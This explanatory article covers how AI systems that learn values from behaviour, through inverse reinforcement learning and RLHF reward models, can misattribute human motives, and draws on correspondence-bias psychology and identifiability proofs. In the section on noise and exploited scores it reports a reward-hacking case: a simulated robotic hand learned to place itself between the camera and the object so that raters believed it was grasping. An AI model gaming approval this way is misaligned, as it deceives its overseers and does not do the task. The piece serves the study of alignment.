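# Motive misattribution when AI systems learn values from human behaviour

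## What it means to give the wrong reason for someone's behaviour

Motive misattribution means explaining a person's behaviour by a goal or value they did not act on. The explanation can be wrong even when it predicts the behaviour correctly. For example, a colleague who takes the stairs every morning may want the exercise or may not know that the building has a lift, and both explanations predict that they will take the stairs tomorrow. A closely related error is correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to a trait or attitude when the situation would explain it. Motive misattribution matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn what people want from what they do.

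Designers rely on behaviour because writing goals down is hard. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always be polite. Nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for either task that a machine couldn't satisfy in some unintended way. Examples of human behaviour are plentiful, but they don't include people's reasons. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, describe a student who has a chatbot complete her homework because she lacks time, although she wants to master the subject. An assistant that tracks only what she does will help her hand off more of her homework.

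### From wants to actions and back

Researchers usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes, or how likely each action is, in each situation. To connect the two, a learning system needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants, beliefs and limits turn into actions. Some papers call the human model a planner or a behavioural model. Misspecification is a mismatch between that assumption and the way the person really behaves, and some of it is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that building a complete human model would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

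The human models in common use are much simpler than that, and most assume that people do what is best for them apart from some random error. The best known is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses better actions exponentially more often:

P(a) = e^(β·v(a)) / Σ e^(β·v(b))

Here v(a) is the value of action a to the person, the sum runs over every available action b, and β is the rationality parameter. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best action as β grows. With β = 2 and two options, the person picks the better one 88% of the time if their values differ by 1, and 99.8% of the time if they differ by 3. Mistakes under this model are random, and mistakes that lose a lot of value are rare.

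Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed actions by using a human model, which predicts how a person with a given reward function would act. The system starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. For each action it observes, it multiplies that probability by the probability the human model gives to the action if the candidate were true. Candidates that make the observed actions more likely gain probability relative to the others. Because every multiplier comes from the human model, a fault in that model affects the calculation again with each new observation.

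IRL is one way of learning from demonstrations, in which a system studies examples of a task done well, such as an expert parking a car. Another is imitation learning, which copies the demonstrator's policy and doesn't need to assume a reward function. According to Skalse and Abate, inferred preferences must match the demonstrator's real intentions if the aim is to find out what the person wants, but the match matters little if the aim is only to reproduce behaviour, as long as the preferences help with the copying.

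Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgements. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps. People first evaluate outputs of an AI system, most often by saying which of two they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned scorer that predicts those preferences. Finally they train the system to produce outputs that score highly. The method remains the predominant way of turning a general language model into a chatbot, according to Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*

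A rater's comparison of two outputs is also behaviour, and the reward model contains a model of the human who made it. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers one output to another is the Boltzmann rule with two options (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*). Developers typically use the same value of β, the rule's rationality parameter, for every rater and every question.

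### A vending machine with swapped labels

Suppose someone has swapped the labels on a vending machine's two buttons, so the one marked "chocolate" delivers crisps and the one marked "crisps" delivers chocolate. A person who wants chocolate, and has no reason to distrust the labels, presses the button marked "chocolate". An observer who knows what each button delivers sees this and tries to work out what the person wanted.

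Suppose that the person values the snack they want at 1 and the other at 0, that β = 2, and that the observer initially considers the person equally likely to want either snack. The probability that the person presses the button then depends on both what they want and what they believe about the button.

| The person wants | The person believes the button delivers | Probability of pressing it |
|---|---|---|
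| crisps | crisps | 0.88 |
| chocolate | crisps | 0.12 |
| chocolate | chocolate | 0.88 |
| crisps | chocolate | 0.12 |

Most IRL systems would assume that the person knows what the button does, and so would use only the first two rows. Someone who wanted crisps would have pressed this button with probability 0.88, and someone who wanted chocolate with probability 0.12. After one press, the system would therefore give crisps a probability of 0.88, which follows correctly from those two rows but is the wrong answer.

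Suppose the person now presses the same button ten times without seeing what comes out, perhaps because the machine sends each order to a friend in another room. Each press multiplies the odds in favour of crisps by e^2, about 7.4. After ten presses, the odds are e^20, about 5 × 10^8 to 1, in favour of the wrong snack. When the system's model of the human is wrong, more data strengthens the error because the system interprets every press using the same false assumption.

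A second observer thinks it equally likely that the label misled the person. This observer uses all four rows, and the two possible wants explain the press equally well: half of 0.88 plus half of 0.12 comes to 0.5 for each. After one press the probability of crisps is 0.5, and after ten it is still 0.5. The observer has learned that the person either wants crisps and knows the wiring or wants chocolate and trusts the label, and nothing in the record favours one over the other. (Whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation is the question of identifiability, which has proofs of its own.)

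If the observer allows a small chance that the label misled the person, the odds on crisps fall far below 5 × 10^8 to 1 but still favour the wrong snack. With that chance set at one in ten, the probability of crisps is 0.80 after the first press and rises towards 0.90 with further presses. It can't exceed 0.90, the probability the observer initially gave to the person knowing the wiring.

A wish for crisps would look much less plausible if the person saw the crisps come out and switched to the other button. It would also help if the person said what they wanted. An online textbook chapter on modelling *social cognition*, or how people reason about each other, describes a similar machine and a customer called Sally, who says she wants a cookie and then presses the button that usually gives a bagel. Because her goal is known, the press is evidence about her knowledge, and in the chapter's example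 the probability that she knows how the machine works drops from one half to one sixth. Inferring a goal from a button press relies on assuming that Sally acts rationally and knows how the machine works. An observer who holds both assumptions fixed can only revise their view of her goal.

### Prediction errors, noise and exploited scores

The first observer at the vending machine expects the person to press the same button again with probability 0.88. The true explanation gives the same figure, so the observer's mistake causes no prediction error. The predictions differ only when something changes, such as when a technician corrects the labels and tells the customers. The observer then expects the person to choose crisps, but the person chooses chocolate. If the observer had to buy the person a present, the mistake would lead to the wrong choice even before the labels were corrected.

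Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, show that a system can predict behaviour accurately while attributing it to the wrong motive. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that attributes the work to a love of boring tasks will predict the person's actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that identifies the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal would make it less accurate than the first system. Training that rewards only accurate prediction may therefore favour the first system, which will keep predicting boring work even after a short cut to the goal appears.

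A system that correctly identifies why someone acts will not necessarily predict their behaviour better than one that gets the reason wrong. One objection is that studying differs in many details from reading for pleasure, so a system that identifies the goal should eventually predict better. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this objection is reasonable but point to a precedent in language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words long predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

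An explanation of someone's behaviour can be wrong even if it predicts what they would do in every imaginable circumstance. In one example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment existed, because he denies the harm or expects to relapse whatever he does. "Bob values smoking" predicts his behaviour well in all those circumstances, but it may still be false.

Noise in the data is a different problem. People's fingers slip and tired raters click on the wrong answer, but these errors fall in all directions and average out over enough observations. Boltzmann rationality is designed to account for them. But Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that human departures from the best choice are mostly systematic. If a bias repeatedly keeps someone from an option they prefer, a system that accounts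 only for random error may conclude that they do not prefer it. Adding raters may not correct this, because their mistakes can be correlated, as Casper and colleagues note.

A third problem to distinguish from motive misattribution is reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a flawed score, raising it without giving people what they wanted. Casper and colleagues describe a case of both. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. People approved because they mistakenly believed the hand was reaching the object. Treating their approval as a wish for that picture misattributed their motive, and the hand's learned trick was reward hacking.

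Motive misattribution and reward exploitation can each occur without the other. A system that only records people's supposed motives, and never acts on them, can get them wrong without exploiting anything. A bug in a reward function can create an opportunity for exploitation even if nobody has misjudged anyone's motives. In RLHF, the two are usually linked by a spurious feature, a property that correlates with what people prefer in the data but is not the reason they prefer it.

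### What an observer can take for a wish

False beliefs like the one in the vending machine example are common in everyday life. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the system assumes the person knew it was closed, it must find another purpose for the trip, such as a fondness for walking. Someone else may take a drug widely known not to work because they believe it works, picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Forgetting can also mislead the system. A person who keeps resetting a forgotten password may look, to a system that reads keystrokes, like someone who enjoys resetting passwords. Conversely, when people know more than the observer supposes, a sensible plan can look irrational.

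A system can also infer the wrong motive when it is mistaken about which options a person had. If it assumes that someone could have taken an action that was unavailable to them, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. For example, if a train line closed years ago and the system treats it as still running, a commuter who never takes the train appears to hate trains. The same problem occurs on feedback forms, where Casper and colleagues call it choice set misspecification. The form leaves out the answer a rater has in mind, so the rater ticks another, and the learner interprets that choice as if the rater had considered only the answers on the form.

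People and animals can keep doing something out of habit after they stop wanting what it gets them. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training carried on, even though they no longer had reason to want the food. People show a similar effect. In a virtual maze, after nine runs along one route, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened up later. Reflexes raise a related difficulty. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back when someone attacks him. Whether his reaction reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand, which a video can't show.

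Economists and psychologists mean something fairly precise by short-sightedness. Evans and colleagues describe hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away might count for only 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they go against their own plan and take the $100.

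Steinhardt and Evans applied inverse reinforcement learning to a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. The standard human model assumes that people act optimally apart from random error. After Alice had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the final day, the model attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

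An observer can also misread patient behaviour by not watching for long enough. Most records of behaviour cover many people briefly, and even long records have gaps. An internet company may log a student's reading every night for months but have no record of the exam or the job that followed.

People also do things badly because they have not yet learned to do them well. A chess beginner who loses a queen did not want to lose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning, and notes that Boltzmann rationality does not cover them, even though it allows for mistakes. To follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, a learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which they have not yet learned.

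Social pressure is the hardest item on the list to separate from a genuine want. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, Owain Evans described someone who has promised to clean the house but cannot resist a friend's last-minute invitation to a party. He asks whether that is a bias or a value the person places on living for the moment. One could add that the person may have gone mainly to avoid disappointing the friend. Evans thinks telling biases from values is difficult or even impossible in general, and a choice like this may not always have one true motive. Some writers have proposed defining a person's real values as the choices they would make after enough reflection. Under that definition, an attributed motive can be wrong even in hard cases like this one, though Steinhardt and Evans add that nobody has yet turned the idea into a practical and safe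 algorithm.

### How often, out of what?

Measuring how often a system gives the wrong reason requires choosing what to count. The simplest measure is the share of the system's inferences about motives that are wrong. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports that a classifier, asked which of four assigned motivations (safety, speed, wanderlust or wealth) lay behind a record of behaviour, was right more than 98% of the time. The true motivation was always one of the four, a guarantee that an observer of ordinary life does not have.

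Reward models don't represent motives as a list, so it is more natural to count their misattributions by learned feature. Verhoeven and colleagues described each chatbot response by 84 features, including its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. One measure of misattribution is the share of features that raise a reward model's score but were not reasons for the raters' choices. Even a small share can matter a great deal. If three of the 84 features were misleading, they would make up less than 4% of the total but might determine which response scores higher in most comparisons.

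The third way to measure misattribution is by how much worse it makes decisions. The standard measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy does, by the true reward function, than the best available policy. A wrong motive may do no harm if, for example, the labels on the vending machine stay swapped and the observer only forecasts button presses. A small error can also do severe harm. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which a learned reward function gives a little weight to something the person wanted only as a means to something else. A system that optimises this function does badly by the true one. The share of inferences that are wrong is therefore not a reliable measure of how often harm occurs.

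All three counts need a true motive to check against, and only some studies have one. The cleanest design sets the motive in advance. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), people first predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the experimenters had fixed, so there was a right answer. When the same project had people predict other people's choices, it no longer had a known motive to check against. Even an assigned motive does not always drive behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that language models were instructed to follow with those that best fitted their choices. Fitting the preferences and decision errors together, and letting the preferences depart from the instructions, generally gave better predictions of choices not used in the fitting. The gap between instructed and fitted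 preferences may also reflect tasks in which different sets of preferences could not be distinguished.

The obvious way to check a motive inferred for a real person is to ask them. When Zhao and colleagues asked users to rate the accuracy of the motives their system had inferred, the mean rating was 1.30 on a scale from −3 to 3. But people can be mistaken about themselves, and they may accept an agreeable explanation more readily than a true one. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important influence on whether they wanted AI help with a piece of writing. Urgency had almost no correlation with their actual choices (about zero), while the effort the task required was the best predictor (about 0.6).

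Developers seldom have an independent check on reward models in ordinary use. They use reward modelling mostly because they do not know the true reward function, so, Casper and colleagues observe, they cannot test the learned one against it directly. Instead, they train a system on the learned score and ask people whether they like its output. This test depends on human approval, as the training did, so a reason misread in training can go unnoticed in testing.

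## How often people misjudge each other's motives

Correspondence bias is the best-known finding from psychologists' research on how people infer each other's motives. In the classic experiments, observers knew that someone had acted under a constraint and still treated the action as a sign of what the person was like.

### Essays on an assigned side

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 Duke University students a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer, and asked them what its author really thought of Castro. For some readers, the exam question let the author choose a side, and for others it told the author either to criticise Castro's Cuba or to defend it. Readers filled in a ten-item attitude scale as they thought the author would, scored from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The readers' own views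 averaged 32 on this scale.

A second experiment, with 97 students, presented the text as the opening of a debate speech. A team adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose. A reader who thought the assignment fully explained the text would have given the same score to debaters assigned to either side.

| Experiment | How the author got the side | Mean score, pro-Castro essay | Mean score, anti-Castro essay | Difference |
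|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer | chose it | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer | assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate speech | chose it | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate speech | assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

In both experiments, assigning the side halved the difference but did not remove it. Readers had noticed that the side was assigned. In the second experiment, those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write a speech on an assigned side themselves, but this did not consistently change their judgements.

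Jones and Harris suspected that the essays about Castro revealed something of their writers' real attitudes, because a student who can produce arguments for Castro may partly believe them. So in a third experiment they used recorded speeches about racial segregation, and let listeners hear the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still attributed different attitudes to speakers assigned to opposite sides.

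Readers disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, scores for the author told to defend Castro had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 3 to 4 points in the other conditions. Some readers disregarded the essay almost completely, and others took it nearly at face value. We therefore can't tell from the experiments what share of readers made a mistake. Nor can we tell how far any reader was from the truth, because the authors were invented and had no real attitudes.

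Later studies used real authors. *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions* (Jennings, 2010) cites work in which participants wrote essays under instruction and also reported their own views. Readers misjudged these writers' views, giving estimates that were closer to the essays than to what the writers said they believed.

### The quiz game

In 1977 Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz ran a mock quiz show and arbitrarily assigned people to be questioners or contestants. Questioners wrote difficult questions from their own obscure knowledge. Contestants answered only four in ten correctly, according to 1cademy's *Quizmaster Study Findings*, a set of textbook notes. Contestants and observers rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than the contestants, but the questioners did not rate themselves higher. The roles explain much of the performance, since questioners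 could choose topics they knew and never had to reveal what they didn't know. The study concerned knowledge rather than motives, but the observers apparently made the same mistake as the essay readers.

In the same year, Ross proposed a general explanation: people underestimate how strongly situations affect behaviour. He called this the fundamental attribution error. Many writers use this name and "correspondence bias" interchangeably, but correspondence bias is a pattern in people's judgements, and the fundamental attribution error is one theory of what causes it.

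The quiz result depends on the details of the game. For a master's thesis, *The Correspondence Bias*, Russell (1992) ran a version with 100 students and found that the bias disappeared when the questioner received ready-made questions and the contestant got six right. In *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, Walker, Christenfeld and Vul tested whether observers ignore the questioner's advantage or estimate it imperfectly. Across five studies, observers took the advantage into account and estimated its size with surprising accuracy.

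### Four causes of correspondence bias

After almost thirty years of experiments, psychologists still had no agreed explanation for the correspondence bias. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, argued that this was because several different mistakes produce the same result. An observer can go wrong at any of four steps: noticing the situation, predicting how people usually behave in it, perceiving what the person did, and comparing the behaviour with the prediction. If the behaviour seems more extreme than expected, the observer attributes it to the person.

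*Lack of awareness.* The observer may not know about the constraint on a person's behaviour. Someone watching a hostage's recorded statement can't see the gun outside the picture. Even an observer who knows the circumstances may not know how the person saw them. Gilbert and Malone imagine a senator who speaks in favour of abortion rights to a women's organisation. That looks like ordinary politics, but if she mistakenly believed she was addressing Catholic priests, the speech would reveal a great deal about her convictions.

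An observer may know about a constraint on someone's behaviour but have unrealistic expectations of how strongly it affects people. People often estimate what others would do by imagining what they would do themselves, and they are poor at predicting their own behaviour. In 1980, Steven Sherman asked college students whether they would write an essay against their own views if an experimenter requested it, and nearly three quarters predicted they would refuse. When he made such a request, about two thirds complied.

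*Inflated categorisation.* Knowing the situation can change what observers think they saw. In a 1976 experiment by Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel, people watched a woman fidget during an interview. Those who believed the topic was sex judged her to be a more anxious person than those who believed it was politics, although her behaviour was identical. Viewers who believed the topic was sex should have attributed her anxiety to the topic rather than to her personality, but that belief also made them see ambiguous fidgeting as anxiety.

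An observer may first judge the person and then correct that judgement for the situation, but not fully. The correction takes effort, and people who are busy with another task tend to correct less.

Observers also sometimes give a person's character too little weight when explaining an act. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, a researcher told participants to give someone what they believed were severe electric shocks. People who hear about the study underestimate how many obeyed. They may therefore assume that those who refused did what anyone would do, although refusal was unusual and was evidence of their character. Gilbert and Malone also describe research in which people overestimated the effect of a watchful supervisor, and so gave an honest worker too little credit for honesty.

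### When the inference is reasonable

The argument that the essay readers made a mistake depends on the assumption that a sufficient explanation rules out others. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world*, give the example of a phone that does not charge. Once the owner learns that the socket is dead, they no longer have a reason to suspect the phone. But an instruction to write an essay is not a sufficient explanation for writing it, because some people refuse.

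The same researchers develop this point in Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias*. In their model, the probability that a person takes an action is:

P(action) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + d))

Here d is the strength of the person's disposition towards the action and s is the strength of the situation's pressure towards it. Negative values count against the action. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with s + d in place of β times the difference in value. An observer who knows s and sees the action can use Bayes' rule to work back to d:

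P(d | action, s) ∝ P(action | d, s) · P(d)

Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all students support Castro (d = 1) and half oppose him (d = −1), and that instructors assign sides without regard to students' views. Given an assignment with s = 2, a neutral student would write a pro-Castro essay 88% of the time.

| Pressure to write a pro-Castro essay | Supporter writes it | Opponent writes it | Probability that the author is a supporter |
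|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Assignment (s = 2) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Almost irresistible (s = 6) | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.50 |

The middle row gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.73) = 0.57. More opponents than supporters refuse the assignment, so supporters are slightly overrepresented among those who complete it. A careful reader should therefore think it slightly more likely that the writer holds the view in the essay. The essay would be uninformative about the writer's view only if almost nobody resisted the pressure to write it.

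When Walker and colleagues' model includes a full range of attitudes instead of two, it reproduces the pattern that Jones and Harris found. The ideal observer infers a strong attitude from a chosen essay and a weaker one in the same direction from an assigned essay. More than 98% of neutral people would have to comply for the inference from an assigned essay to disappear almost completely, but only two thirds of people complied with Sherman's request.

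The account also explains results that the fundamental attribution error doesn't predict. In 1982, George Quattrone reversed the task by telling readers an essay writer's attitude and asking how much pressure the writer had been under. Readers inferred pressure even when the writer's known views were enough to explain the essay. People who habitually overlook situations would not do this, but the inference makes sense if attitudes, like situations, only make an action more likely. In another experiment, readers who saw a weak essay on an assigned side concluded that the writer probably held the opposite view.

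This defence is limited because Walker and colleagues chose plausible values for the strength of the pressure and the spread of attitudes instead of measuring them, so their model matches the pattern of the results but not their exact size. They also acknowledge that a Bayesian model can fit almost any bias if it assumes that people underestimate the influence of situations, which would only redescribe the bias. Better evidence comes from a 1995 study by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, who repeated the Castro experiment and also asked readers for the relevant probabilities. Readers assumed on average that 85% of people would comply, and their judgements of the author were consistent with their own assumptions.

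Jennings distinguishes consistent judgements from true ones and concludes that readers probably reason coherently from mistaken beliefs about how authors respond to instructions. He also notes that saying a side was assigned does not explain how the instructor chose it. If debate coaches tend to give students the side the students already favour, an assigned speech is evidence of the debater's opinion. The dispute is therefore mostly about where the error arises. On the rational account, it arises from what people assume about the situation, so correcting that assumption should correct the judgement.

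### Actors, observers and culture

A related claim is that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's behaviour by character. Textbooks long treated this *actor–observer asymmetry* as well established. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 published studies and found average effects between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how the studies scored the explanations. After he corrected for possible publication bias, the average was zero. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones.

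Malle's result undermines the idea that people generally prefer to explain others' actions by their character. It does not refute Jones and Harris, because his analysis covered the causes people cite for an action, not the attitudes they infer from it. *Candidate Articles Excluded from Meta-Analysis After Full Inspection*, a supplement to his paper, lists 95 articles he excluded, nine of them because they measured inferences about traits or attitudes.

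Malle and his colleagues later argued that people explain most deliberate actions by the actor's reasons, so asking whether they attribute those actions to the person or the situation is the wrong question. In their later studies, people mentioned beliefs more often relative to desires when explaining their own actions than when explaining someone else's. An observer who thinks of desires first is likely to make the vending machine mistake of taking a false belief for a desire.

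Cross-cultural findings are mixed. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, American adults attributed the bad behaviour of people they knew to character more often than Indian adults did. Some studies using the essay task found a weaker bias in East Asian readers than in American readers, and others found no difference. Jennings and Kaiping Peng's model could reproduce one set of Japanese and American results by changing only the readers' assumptions about which opinions are common in the population, not the assumed force of the instruction. Those assumptions were speculative, but the example shows that two groups can score differently without one paying more attention to situations.

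### Inferring goals from movements and choices

Experiments on bias use situations that make behaviour misleading, so they can't show how often people go wrong in ordinary life. The psychologist David Funder similarly argued in 1987 that an error in a laboratory task may not be a mistake in a broader sense. Other researchers have asked how people infer goals when the circumstances are visible.

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations. The animation stopped partway, and viewers rated how likely each destination was to be the goal. The researchers compared these ratings with a model that works much like IRL and assumes that the figure usually takes efficient steps towards its goal. The best version, which allowed the figure to change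 goals, correlated with people's average ratings at above 0.9. Viewers also did not treat a detour around a wall as a sign that the figure wanted to go somewhere else.

Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp studied choices instead of movements in *People Learn Other People's Preferences Through Inverse Decision-Making* (2017). Participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. The ranking depends on the alternatives, because someone who gives up several attractive things to get one item provides stronger evidence of wanting it than someone who picks a bag that happens to contain it. A model that inferred preferences by inverting a standard theory of choice made predictions in line with these rankings. In a further experiment, participants did not expect choosers to pick the best option every time.

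Both studies show that people take options and obstacles into account when these are visible, but neither directly measures how often people are right about real motives. The correlations compare people's judgements with a model's, and the figure in the maze had no real motives. People and the model could agree closely and both be wrong about someone who believed that a door was locked. People's everyday success in judging motives also depends on sharing many assumptions with those they watch, and a machine has to acquire these assumptions.

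### What carries over to machines

A learning system can make the essay readers' mistake without having human psychology. Walker and colleagues give the example of a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar. On a scale where the average visitor's generosity is 0, an ideal observer who knows that nobody is watching estimates this visitor's at 0.39. If the observer knows that a member of staff is pressing visitors to give, the estimate falls to 0.08. A system whose data do not record the staff member would estimate 0.39 in both cases. Its arithmetic would be correct, but the second estimate would be nearly five times too high because the system treated the visitor as free from pressure.

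The same misattribution could happen in RLHF if a developer's written guidelines tell raters to prefer cautious answers. A rater who follows the guidelines may disagree with them, just as the assigned author may disagree with the essay. A reward model fitted to the ratings alone cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the rater's own preference, and collecting more ratings under the same guidelines would not help.

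Gilbert and Malone's causes apply to AI systems to different degrees. Lack of awareness corresponds to a constraint missing from the data or from the system's model of the human, and unrealistic expectations correspond to a wrong value for the constraint's strength. A system that labels behaviour before interpreting it could also reproduce inflated categorisation, if it uses the context to choose the label and then treats the label as independent evidence. Incomplete correction, at least in the human form that comes from limited attention, does not carry over to a program that applies Bayes' rule, because the program evaluates the person and the situation together. Language models might still pick up human habits of explanation from their training text, but only tests of those models can settle whether they do.

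## Proofs that behaviour alone does not fix a person's motives

An AI system may overrate a museum visitor's generosity because its data leave out the member of staff pressing for donations. Including that fact would make its estimate more accurate. But computer scientists and economists studying identifiability have proved that no record of behaviour, however complete, can reveal a person's motives without some assumption about how people turn wants into actions.

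### Different rewards, same behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward function belongs to this set if it makes each observed action worth at least as much as every alternative. There may be infinitely many such functions, and they always include the one that gives zero reward everywhere, because a person who wants nothing has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

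Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change what the person wants, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to the reward for every situation is also harmless, because the person receives it whatever they do. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations therefore describe the same wants as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

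Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It adds a bonus when the person enters a situation and takes it back when they leave:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose we add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward a person gets for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ assigns any number to each situation, and γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Over a whole course of action the bonuses cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting point. Every plan from the same start gains or loses that amount, so the best plan remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that any change other than scaling the rewards or adding such bonuses may alter the best plan, unless one knows more about the environment.

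Suppose a commuter can get to the office by walking to the station and taking a train, or by taking a bus straight there. Arriving by train is worth 10 to her, arriving by the more expensive bus is worth 8, and γ = 0.9. From home, the train route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she takes it. Now let Φ be 5 at the station and 0 elsewhere. The reshaped reward function gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for walking to the station and 10 − 5 = 5 for taking the train. The train route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 and the bus 8, so the predicted behaviour is the same. But the reshaped function implies that she enjoys the walk to the station, which she only wanted as a way to get to work.

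The mistake does no harm as long as the bonus depends on reaching the station, but many systems attach rewards to actions instead of results. Suppose the footpath closes, and anyone who sets out along it ends up back at home. A system that has recorded 4.5 for setting out will now recommend doing so again and again, because the total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 exceeds the bus's value of 8. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a real case of this kind. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely when its training method had mixed the reward with the effects of its original body, but it developed a new crawling gait when training had separated the reward from a shaping term.

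An observer who mistakes a means for an end also loses useful information. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL system might record that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It could not then infer that she wants to avoid the flu, or predict what else she might do to avoid it.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test: ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The paper also shows how much the assumed human model affects what an observer can learn. If the person always acts optimally, their behaviour reveals which actions are best but little about how much better they are. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule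 and the observer knows β, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the differences in value. Positive scaling is then no longer a source of ambiguity, but potential shaping still is.

Behaviour can also leave unclear which outcomes of an action a person values. Suppose a shop sells sealed bags of sweets, half containing mints and half liquorice, and a customer's purchases show that a bag is worth 1 to her on average. She may value mints at 2 and liquorice at 0, or the reverse. If the shop starts putting liquorice in three quarters of the bags, a bag is worth 0.5 to her on average if she likes mints and 1.5 if she likes liquorice. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's consequences change, a reward function can fit the old environment perfectly and still give that action any average reward in the new one. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on how an action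 turns out, as they do with the sweets.

### What observing more environments can settle

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* covers differences such as units and added constants, which do not affect behaviour in any environment, and the zero reward function, which fits any behaviour. No experiment can remove it. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions both fit the behaviour seen in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

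One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y if reaching x takes 11 steps or more and reaching y takes 4 or fewer, which shows that y is attractive and roughly how it compares with x.

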